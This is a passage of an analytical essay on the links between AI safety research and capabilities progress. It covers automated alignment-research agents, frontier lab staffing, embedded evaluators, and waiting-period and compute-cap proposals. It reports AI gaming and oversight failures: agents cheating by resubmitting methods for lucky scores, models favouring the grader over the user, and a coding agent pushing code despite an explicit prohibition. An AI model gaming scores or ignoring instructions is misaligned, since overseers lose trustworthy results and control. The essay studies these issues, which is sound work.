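Safety research doubles the overall risk with the cautious company, because the system becomes safe enough to deploy but is still dangerous. With the reckless company, it cuts the risk by three-quarters. A company might well deploy at a level of risk that is bad for the world, since it gets the profits and other people bear most of the harm.

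Companies have behaved in both ways. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, but several companies released models in 2025 despite doubts about biological weapons. Those companies added safeguards first, as the argument predicts, but they probably wouldn't have kept the models off the market for years if the safeguards hadn't been available.

The argument has some good replies. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix obvious failures, so they would do much of that work even if everyone else stopped. The research most likely to disappear would be work that doesn't help sell anything, such as research on failures that only appear in much more powerful systems. People worried about catastrophe probably want to keep that research most.

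In reply to an online post calling for a stop, one reader estimated that at least ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, and they were all equally good at it, he argued, capabilities work would grow by at most 10%, while ending safety research would remove all of the safety work. This is a good reason to expect the typical safety researcher to have little effect on capabilities. It is a weaker argument for exceptional cases, because a small team that removes a major obstacle, as the RLHF team may have done, can have a large effect despite its size.

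Some people also oppose fixing failures that are easy to see and understand, because they fear this will leave only failures that nobody can anticipate. But leaving the obvious failures in place doesn't remove the hidden ones, since an AI system can have both. Christiano compared avoiding RLHF to opposing a simpler tax system so that people will hate taxes more. Keeping the system complicated might reduce taxes a little, but it makes the remaining ones more painful.

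The argument also applies to only part of the field. A method that makes a chatbot more polite helps sell it, while a test that finds a model can hack a bank may delay its release. It would make more sense to ask whether each project fixes dangerous failures or only embarrassing ones.

### AI agents that do alignment research

AI models can now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do safety research.

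Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and got a score from a separate evaluator. It then posted the result for the other agents to see and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result. Improving from 40% to 70% on a benchmark, for example, closes half the gap. The evaluator combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40% (√(0.8 × 0.2)), and a method that fails to improve even one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

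The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and improve their ideas while the humans couldn't, and because their result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts.

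The evaluator rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but it didn't reject methods that made the model better at them. The check therefore protects against an alignment tax but doesn't limit capabilities externalities. Someone could use the same setup to look for these externalities by reporting gains as well as losses.

#### Could the same agents do capabilities research?

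Little in Chen and colleagues' setup is specific to safety. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with coding or mathematics benchmarks, the agents could go through the same loop of reading, proposing, training and scoring, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They have published their code. They expect that capabilities may improve faster than alignment because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks is consistent with this expectation.

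These agents might not be able to design a frontier model, because they worked on small models with very short training runs, and many ideas that work at that scale fail at a larger one. But capabilities researchers also face that problem, so it doesn't give safety research an advantage.

The hardest safety research may benefit least from automation. An agent can improve a score quickly, but a good score doesn't rule out the rare failures that Navaie wants safety researchers to focus on. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. The agents may make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. Since many agents share the same weights and training, they may all make the same mistake, so agreement between them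 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. If this works as well outside the audit, alignment training could take much less time and data. A company could then finish its next model sooner, unless it spent the saved time looking for failures that the audit missed.

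## Should safety-minded researchers work at the frontier or away from it?

According to the older answer, safety researchers work far from risky capabilities and are best placed to make systems safe. These claims are in tension, because a researcher who can test safeguards on a frontier model or argue against its release usually works for the company that builds it and helps that company succeed.

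### How people worried about AI came to build it

For more than a decade, some of the field's best-known safety-minded people have worked at the frontier. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, cofounded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis. Hassabis has said that when AI gets close to superintelligence, the best thing might be to pause work on performance and analyse the systems in minute detail. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015, and its founding statement warned of how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". In 2021, a group that included OpenAI safety researchers left to start Anthropic, which they presented as a more careful alternative. Several of Anthropic's founders and leaders had worked on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3.

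In 2022, Scott Alexander guessed that DeepMind's founders had hoped to gather the most talented researchers under careful leaders, so that the group could take its time checking its work instead of racing. He thought the founding of OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, and Anthropic later joined it. All three companies may be more careful than whoever would otherwise have led the field. But a plan that depends on one careful leader stops working once several groups try it.

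### Who is still far from the frontier?

Many academics work away from the frontier, since they have no part in training frontier models. Many theorists do too, although a theorist can also have close ties to frontier companies. Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical approach to alignment in case today's methods fail completely. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs safety practices across OpenAI. Before that he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and he co-invented the human-feedback training that made ChatGPT possible.

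Despite his ties to OpenAI, he said in three public lectures in 2026 that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and that people should probably slow down now.

Outside evaluators can have extensive access to frontier models without building them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text the models write while reasoning. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it also received a version without the usual guardrails.

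That access came with conditions. METR did the June work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before it was published. So evaluators can avoid helping to build a dangerous model and still need its developer's permission to publish what they find about it.

### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei supports working at the frontier because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. In his November essay, he argues that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its responsible practices to hire the same people. Its published risk analyses also help the public judge what AI companies are doing.

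When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from Amodei, and it reflects well on his company, but at least one public case fits his account. After Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

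Amodei concedes that the strategy involves "a real tension". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that this drawback is growing.

He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. In response, thezvi argues that if a company can set a good example from second place, it has less reason to race for first. He also considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks persuading other companies to match them wouldn't justify a faster race to superintelligence.

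Amodei's footnote is also in tension with another remark from Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". In a list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin gave that remark as a reason to doubt the company, along with its $500 billion in computing deals, its chip design team and its heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered with a list of Anthropic's choices, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological requests very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that these choices had cost Anthropic a lot. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up revenue for safety several times and still speed up the field overall.

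Anthropic relied on the placement argument again in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In its new policy, it warned that if only some developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But this reasoning would justify carrying on at almost any level of risk, as long as someone less careful was close behind. The only limit on it is Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, a judgment Anthropic would make itself.

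Working at a frontier lab doesn't necessarily give safety researchers the power to decide what it does. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in early 2026. In his farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He was describing himself and society as well as the company, so the criticism of Anthropic is mild. However, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders might never have known there was anything to object to.

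### Oil companies and environmentalists

Scott Alexander found the closeness between safety researchers and AI companies strange. He wrote that AI safety works like an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon does "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace does "fossil fuel safety", and everyone goes to the same parties. In his parody, Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

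Alexander mostly defended working with AI companies, though people often cite the comparison as an argument against it. The companies paid for good safety teams, gave them access to the latest models, and might help with stopgap measures such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. He also shared the common fear of a backlash from AI researchers, and thought the case for turning against the companies was pretty slim.

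The comparison is also flawed because climate scientists don't need an oil well to study the climate, while some alignment problems appear only in capable models, most of which companies own.

Alexander's worry about hostility looks less serious than it did in 2022. In the July 2026 letter, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace development. Evidently, many people who build AI don't see talk of slowing down as an attack. His point about access has held up better, since companies still decide who gets to study their best models.

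### Would someone else do the job?

Nate Soares called pushing the frontier forward "highly anti-social" and asked everyone doing it to stop, in a request quoted in the online essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. He made an exception for people who advance capabilities only as a regrettable side effect of alignment research. His request therefore applies to an engineer who makes the next model larger, but not obviously to a safety researcher at the same company.

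One common reply is that quitting achieves nothing, because the company would hire someone equally able who cares less about safety. A member of Lightcone, which runs an online forum where people discuss AI risk, called this "badly mistaken". Few people push the frontier forward, and the best candidate for such a job is often much better than the next best. If the next candidate would get 80% as much done, quitting removes a fifth of the job's contribution. The replacement may also come from another AI company, which then has a vacancy of its own.

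The objection is stronger for star researchers than for the hundreds of capable engineers whom a rich company could replace within weeks. It also doesn't settle whether a star should leave, because a star who cares about safety may have more influence over the company than anyone else who shares that concern. The Lightcone member would probably give that influence little weight, since they thought that whoever "wins" the race only dies sooner.

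*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that if many people left, companies would be left with staff who don't worry about AI, and would hire fewer alignment researchers and take less notice of research done elsewhere. A pause might also become less likely. Governments and journalists listen to warnings about AI partly because some of the people giving them built the technology, and the 2023 statement on extinction listed such people first among its signatories. If everyone worried about AI had avoided the field, its experts would all be telling governments not to worry.

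A reader's long reply to the essay accepted most of these drawbacks but added that if worried people stay away, leading companies have fewer careful staff, and presumably also make less progress. The reader advised deciding case by case and continuing to check. After a while, someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should ask what they are working on, whether they are arguing for anything, and whether their colleagues are influencing them more than they are influencing their colleagues. This is better advice than a rule for everyone, though it is hardest to follow for the people who most need it, since someone whose views have drifted may no longer see the problem.

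### Should safety researchers keep some results secret?

People can also create distance by controlling what they study and publish. In 2018, MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", keeping results inside the organisation unless someone made a specific case for releasing them, usually for an expected safety benefit. Soares supports interpretability research but has asked researchers to keep it private if it reveals anything that could significantly advance capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, went further, and their simplest suggestion was to choose topics with no use for capabilities. Failing that, interpretability researchers could choose safer questions within their field or share results only with selected people.

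The essay also lists Connor Leahy among those who want people worried about AI to leave capabilities work, even though he runs an AI company.

The case for secrecy is strongest when a researcher has an insight that, if correct, everyone will have to discover before they can build AGI. Publishing it now would bring AGI closer. Keeping it quiet does relatively little harm to safety, according to the long reply, because someone else will eventually publish it, and the researcher can then talk freely about the alignment work that depends on it. In the meantime, the researcher can keep thinking about it in private.

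*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that secrecy has spread far beyond such cases and is paralysing alignment research. Working out how to build an *aligned* general intelligence requires learning something about how to build a general intelligence at all. The most promising alignment research will therefore nearly always have uses for capabilities, and researchers who avoid everything with such uses will avoid the work most likely to succeed. Secrecy also keeps safety findings from the engineers who build the most powerful systems.

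The essay distinguishes individual withdrawal from other ways of slowing AI. A government can stop everyone, and companies can agree to stop together, but when individuals withdraw, only people who already care about the danger slow down, and the world gets a small delay in return. In a comment on the essay, its author wrote that this seems like a good trade partly because of fear. The comment argues that people dread making things worse more than they value making things better, and that fear leads them to believe in vague harms from publishing while doubting equally vague benefits.

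MIRI's experience supports part of the criticism. Someone involved in its secret work later said that staff had avoided even private conversations with other alignment researchers because they feared that MIRI's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's work. This person now thinks that the staff didn't have enough evidence for that fear and should have shared more. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrets would have been useful to capabilities researchers, because they don't know what the secrets were.

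Neither side has measured how much secrecy slows capabilities or how much it slows alignment. Both effects could be small. Publishing a theoretical insight that few people understand does little harm, and the insight does little good if kept private. The case for secrecy is much clearer when a result gives developers a method they could use almost immediately. Safety researchers sometimes produce such results, as the recent history of human-feedback training shows.

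### Does capabilities work teach people about alignment?

Kaj Sotala argued in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn't discussed more* (2022) that capabilities research can help alignment. He reasoned that alignment researchers need to know how AGI works, that nobody yet knows, and that more capabilities research is the way to find out. He also thought it better to do that research early, while limited computing power kept it slow, than to risk a sudden burst of progress later.

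Sotala used to research AI strategy but gave it up because everything he wrote rested on guesses about what AGI would look like. He also pointed to InstructGPT, which would respond with confident nonsense when it didn't have the answer. Even a company that only wanted accurate answers would have to deal with this, so capabilities researchers would have their own reasons to study something like deception.

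One reader agreed with the principle but complained that most capabilities research doesn't try to understand anything. The reader compared it to testing engine designs to see which run well, and said engineers would learn far more by opening the engine and fitting sensors throughout it. Another reader answered that someone has to build the engine before anyone can put sensors in it.

Other readers asked what early capabilities research gains. If it only brings AGI closer without making its arrival more gradual, the effect is like putting every alignment researcher to sleep for some years and waking them for the final stretch. One reader used invented numbers to compare having 10 years before AGI, with the right kind of AI available to study only in the last 2, with having 6 years and the right kind available throughout. If a year of research with the right kind of AI is worth *k* years without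 it, the longer period is worth 8 + 2*k* and the shorter one 6*k*, so the shorter one is better only if *k* is more than 2. That isn't an absurd value, but anyone who thinks alignment researchers can already do plenty of useful work would choose a lower one.

Sotala was right that people would see new kinds of misbehaviour in more capable models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI which found that, during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over what the user asked for.

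He also hoped that many small insights might combine into a solution, but the record on that is worse. According to Christiano, penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and developers can't yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. So far, capable models have helped researchers find alignment problems more than solve them. It also doesn't follow that a safety researcher should help build the next model, since several companies will build it anyway and the researcher only needs access to it.

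### One team or two?

Stuart Russell has questioned whether safety should be a separate subject. He points out that civil engineers don't treat building bridges that stay up as a speciality within bridge-building. If AI worked the same way, a developer who couldn't explain how a system would stay under control would not have finished designing it.

This aim is hard to fault, but it is premature as a description of AI in 2026. Engineers can calculate what load a bridge will carry before they build it, while AI developers mostly have to train a model to find out what it does. Even bridge builders don't decide alone what is safe. Countries have codes and inspectors because a company that wants to finish on time may convince itself that thinner steel is good enough.

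Mathur reported that Anthropic has a plan close to Russell's idea. Before adding a new training method to a training run, the company would assess how safe the method is and how easily people could monitor the result. The same people would have to think about both questions.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

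A merger can bring safety researchers into decisions earlier, before a model is finished and hard to change, but it can also leave them reporting to someone whose main job is to ship it. The organisation chart doesn't show which has happened. A better sign is whether a safety researcher who objects can take the matter to someone who isn't also responsible for the schedule.

### Moving people from capabilities to safety

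Anthropic moved dozens of employees to safety projects before announcing in November that it was moving more than 100 others. According to Mathur, the first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams and went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The second group included some of the company's senior technical leaders.

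These people were doing capabilities work a few weeks earlier, so the claim about distance clearly doesn't apply to them. Their skills are the reason for moving them. Someone who has built reinforcement learning environments knows how models learn to exploit them, and Anthropic is now trying to strengthen those environments to improve alignment. Unlike hiring from outside, the transfer also takes experienced staff away from capabilities work.

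Some of the new work is ordinary security rather than safety research in the usual sense. It includes fixing more than 18,000 weaknesses that Anthropic found in its own systems and building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. This protects the public from thieves who might misuse a model, but also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. The company could also move everyone back in January, when it starts pretraining its next model.

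OpenAI has been less specific. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says both companies have committed to investing more in safety since September and have kept releasing frontier models. A general commitment is weaker evidence than a transfer of named teams, especially from OpenAI, which reportedly never gave its earlier alignment team the computing power it had promised. Safety researchers without enough chips can't run many of their experiments, so staff numbers alone can overstate how much a company has changed.

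### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to have inside access to an AI company while staying independent of it. They work inside the company but for a different employer, and they don't help build the models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a role in which they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about their use, and talk to employees. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report what they find.

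In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants such evaluators because it can't publish everything that bears on safety, as some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company instead shows the evidence to the evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has set up three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. METR is at the highest level. Its publishing rights are similar to those at the middle level, and it has about as much access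 as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms of the agreements differ a great deal. ITPro also reported that California sued OpenAI the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

| Evaluator | What it examines | A notable limit |
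|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or oversight | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed |
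| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms are better than those in the June arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can publicly explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

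The extra time also matters. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output, one of them admitted, was often wrong or overconfident. Their time on site came to 18 person-days, compared with about 500 for six people working full time for four months.

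#### Is this "employee-like access"?

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November programme was much narrower. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

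This restriction undermines one of the main purposes of being there. Employees can tell an evaluator what to look for, but those with the most worrying information may be the least willing to have the company told about the conversation. They had particular reason to be nervous because, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three said the new arrangements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know from experience how it treats outside investigators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much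 more, and that nobody had a good answer.

thezvi noticed another gap. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although that is the main thing an embedded evaluator could do that an ordinary tester couldn't. He still welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. It also gives them source code, training data and monitoring records, which outside testers rarely see. The evaluators seem to have more access than outside testers but much less than employees.

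METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to the promise, but it shares a weakness with OpenAI's programme. Each company chooses its own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially, but admits there is no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. Governments could reduce that pressure by choosing the evaluators themselves and paying them through a levy on the companies.

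## If capabilities work is slowed, what safety work may continue?

Anthropic is testing a rule that depends on distinguishing safety research from capabilities research. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for alignment, security and safety work from the first day.

Any slowdown that exempts safety research requires someone to decide which projects qualify before anyone knows what the results will be useful for. A company can continue capabilities research by calling it safety work if the definition is too loose, but safety researchers lose the models they most need to study if it is too strict.

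Governments could avoid the problem by restricting only public release, but that would do little to slow development. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a company's internal use of a powerful model could be unacceptably risky, and that thieves might steal the model's weights even if nobody was using it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* advised against delaying release unless the company also delays development and internal use. The main proposals therefore restrict what companies do before release.

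| | Waiting period | Cap on research computing | Permission based on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Using a new model to improve later ones | Computing power for AI research | Training, using or releasing a model without adequate safeguards |
| What it spares | Safety work with the new model, and all work with older ones | Research within the cap, plus safety research if the cap exempts it | Work on models that meet the requirements |
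| Who decides | The company today, or an agency under Amodei's proposed law | Whoever sets the cap and measures computing use | The company under a voluntary policy, or an agency under a law |
| An easy way to evade it | Calling capabilities work safety work | Using computers that nobody counts | Writing a persuasive but misleading safety report |

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Amodei compared a waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He said even a short delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He also said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

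The exemption gives safety researchers a 14-day head start. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If it finished training frontier models at the same interval, its safety researchers would be the only people using the best model for research about 29% of the time (14 of every 48 days).

Other companies don't have to wait. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

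A critic at techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but the critic points out that Amodei named nobody to check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. The critic compares the rule to written instructions for coding agents, which one of his own agents broke twice by sending code to a shared repository after he had forbidden it in capital letters.

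Anthropic could partly address this objection by using software to lock capabilities teams out of the new model for two weeks. That would prevent careless breaches, but it would not stop a team that described its capabilities project as alignment research, though the critic has not found evidence that any team has done so. METR already examines Anthropic's safety practices from inside the company, so it would be well placed to look for mislabeled projects if Anthropic asked it to.

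Two of the rule's terms are also open to dispute. A company might disagree with an auditor about whether a model "advances the frontier", especially if a competitor already has a better one. It's unclear when training ends, since developers keep adjusting a model after pretraining. A company that started counting the two weeks early could spend them finishing the model and lose almost nothing.

Fourteen days is short for a thorough safety test. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. That is about 28 calendar days, twice Anthropic's wait. Testers can start earlier on unfinished versions, but a fixed wait doesn't guarantee that they will find a hidden flaw before it ends.

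### Making the wait a law

The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would apply to every frontier company. It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

He presents this as a way to limit recursive self-improvement without banning all of it. Lifland quotes him saying that companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs like writing code to filter data or making calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, an AI model might one day build its successor with no human involvement. A waiting period applies to all capabilities work with the new model and none with the old one, so regulators wouldn't have to decide how much automation is too much, though they would still have to decide what counts as capabilities work.

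annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out a version that an outsider could check more easily:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It sends an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
2. For a fixed number of days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
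3. Meanwhile, the developer may keep training the model.
4. When the wait ends, staff may use that checkpoint for other work.

Changing a model's weights changes its hash, so an auditor who can check the model in use can tell if the developer registered a different one. The hash doesn't show what people do with the model, so the auditor would need other records for that.

annawang decided against stopping training during the wait. Developers might respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing, and unused research ideas would pile up until training resumed.

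The proposal would also prevent companies from avoiding the wait by making a series of small improvements. Suppose a law covers any model that is 5 points better than its predecessor on some scale, and a company trains three models in a row, each 3 points better than the last. The law would cover none of them, although the third is 9 points better than the model the company started with. annawang would compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, so the second model would have to wait because it is 6 points better than the starting model.

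An auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint in an emergency, for example if another model was already causing damage and a newly trained model could counter it. The body that sets the standards would then have to confirm or cancel the exception.

annawang's exemption is narrower than Anthropic's. An alignment researcher at Anthropic can ask the new model to invent a training method during the wait, but annawang would allow only safety testing. An inspector can recognise a safety test more easily than "alignment work", so the narrower exemption is harder to abuse. The price is that safety researchers lose most of their head start.

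### How much time would a wait gain?

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long these restrictions would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Restriction | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
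| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

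Lifland's figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he made the generous assumptions that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. A law that covered only big improvements would gain less time.

The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on during a wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

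Suppose each new model takes researchers 12 months to build without AI help. Model A doubles their speed, Model B triples it and Model C quadruples it. With no waiting period, they use A to build B in 6 months, B to build C in 4, and C to build D in 3, so they finish D 13 months after they start using A.

If the researchers instead wait 2 months before using each new model, they keep using A for 2 months after training B and do 4 months' worth of work. That work would have taken 1.33 months with B, so they lose 0.67 months. Waiting to use C delays them another 0.5 months by the same reasoning. D therefore arrives 1.17 months late, or about five weeks, although the two waits total 4 months.

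In general, if the wait ends before the next model is ready, it costs

*wait* × (1 − *speed with the old model* ÷ *speed with the new model*).

A 60-day wait would set the researchers' work back 30 days if the new model doubled their speed, but only about 5 days if it made them 10% faster. These delays add up across successive models, so repeated 60-day waits can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days.

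The six-week pretraining delay has a smaller effect because it applied to one training run and Anthropic continued its other research. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might use the time for post-training as part of its normal cycle, but nobody there had the information to answer.

The two sets of estimates look consistent, but they don't confirm each other, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate, and Lifland works for that group. If the model exaggerates how much a new AI system speeds up research, both sets of estimates probably overstate the delay. An independent check would require measuring how much faster researchers work with each new AI system than with the one before it.

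Even if the estimates are right, a 60-day wait would gain about 126 days, far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. If the gain grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would take a wait of about 174 days. The real figure would probably be higher, because the longer wait gains less per day of waiting (2.1 days for the 60-day wait, compared with 2.6 for the 14-day wait). A much stricter option, which the AI Futures Project has discussed according to annawang, would allow AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier.

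### Capping the computing power for research

Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. A company under this limit could use its newest model immediately but would have less computing power for experiments and for running AI research agents. The limits in the MIRI draft, by contrast, apply mainly to the size of each training run.

A mild cap might not slow companies much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power falls behind less than one might expect. If each step takes ten times as much, halving a company's computing power sets it back by only 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3).

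A cap might have a larger effect once AI agents do most of the research, since the agents also need chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, halving the computing power for experiments alone would slow discovery by about 29% (1 − √0.5). If agents did nearly all the labour and their computing power were halved too, discovery would slow by about 50%.

Regulators would have to choose whether the cap covers safety research. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research, 10 of them for safety, and a new cap allows it 50:

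- If the cap covers all research, inspectors don't need to separate safety from capabilities. But the company could cut safety to 2 units and keep 48 for capabilities.
- If the cap exempts safety research, the 10 units are secure. But the company could relabel 20 units of capabilities work as safety and use 70 units for capabilities in all.
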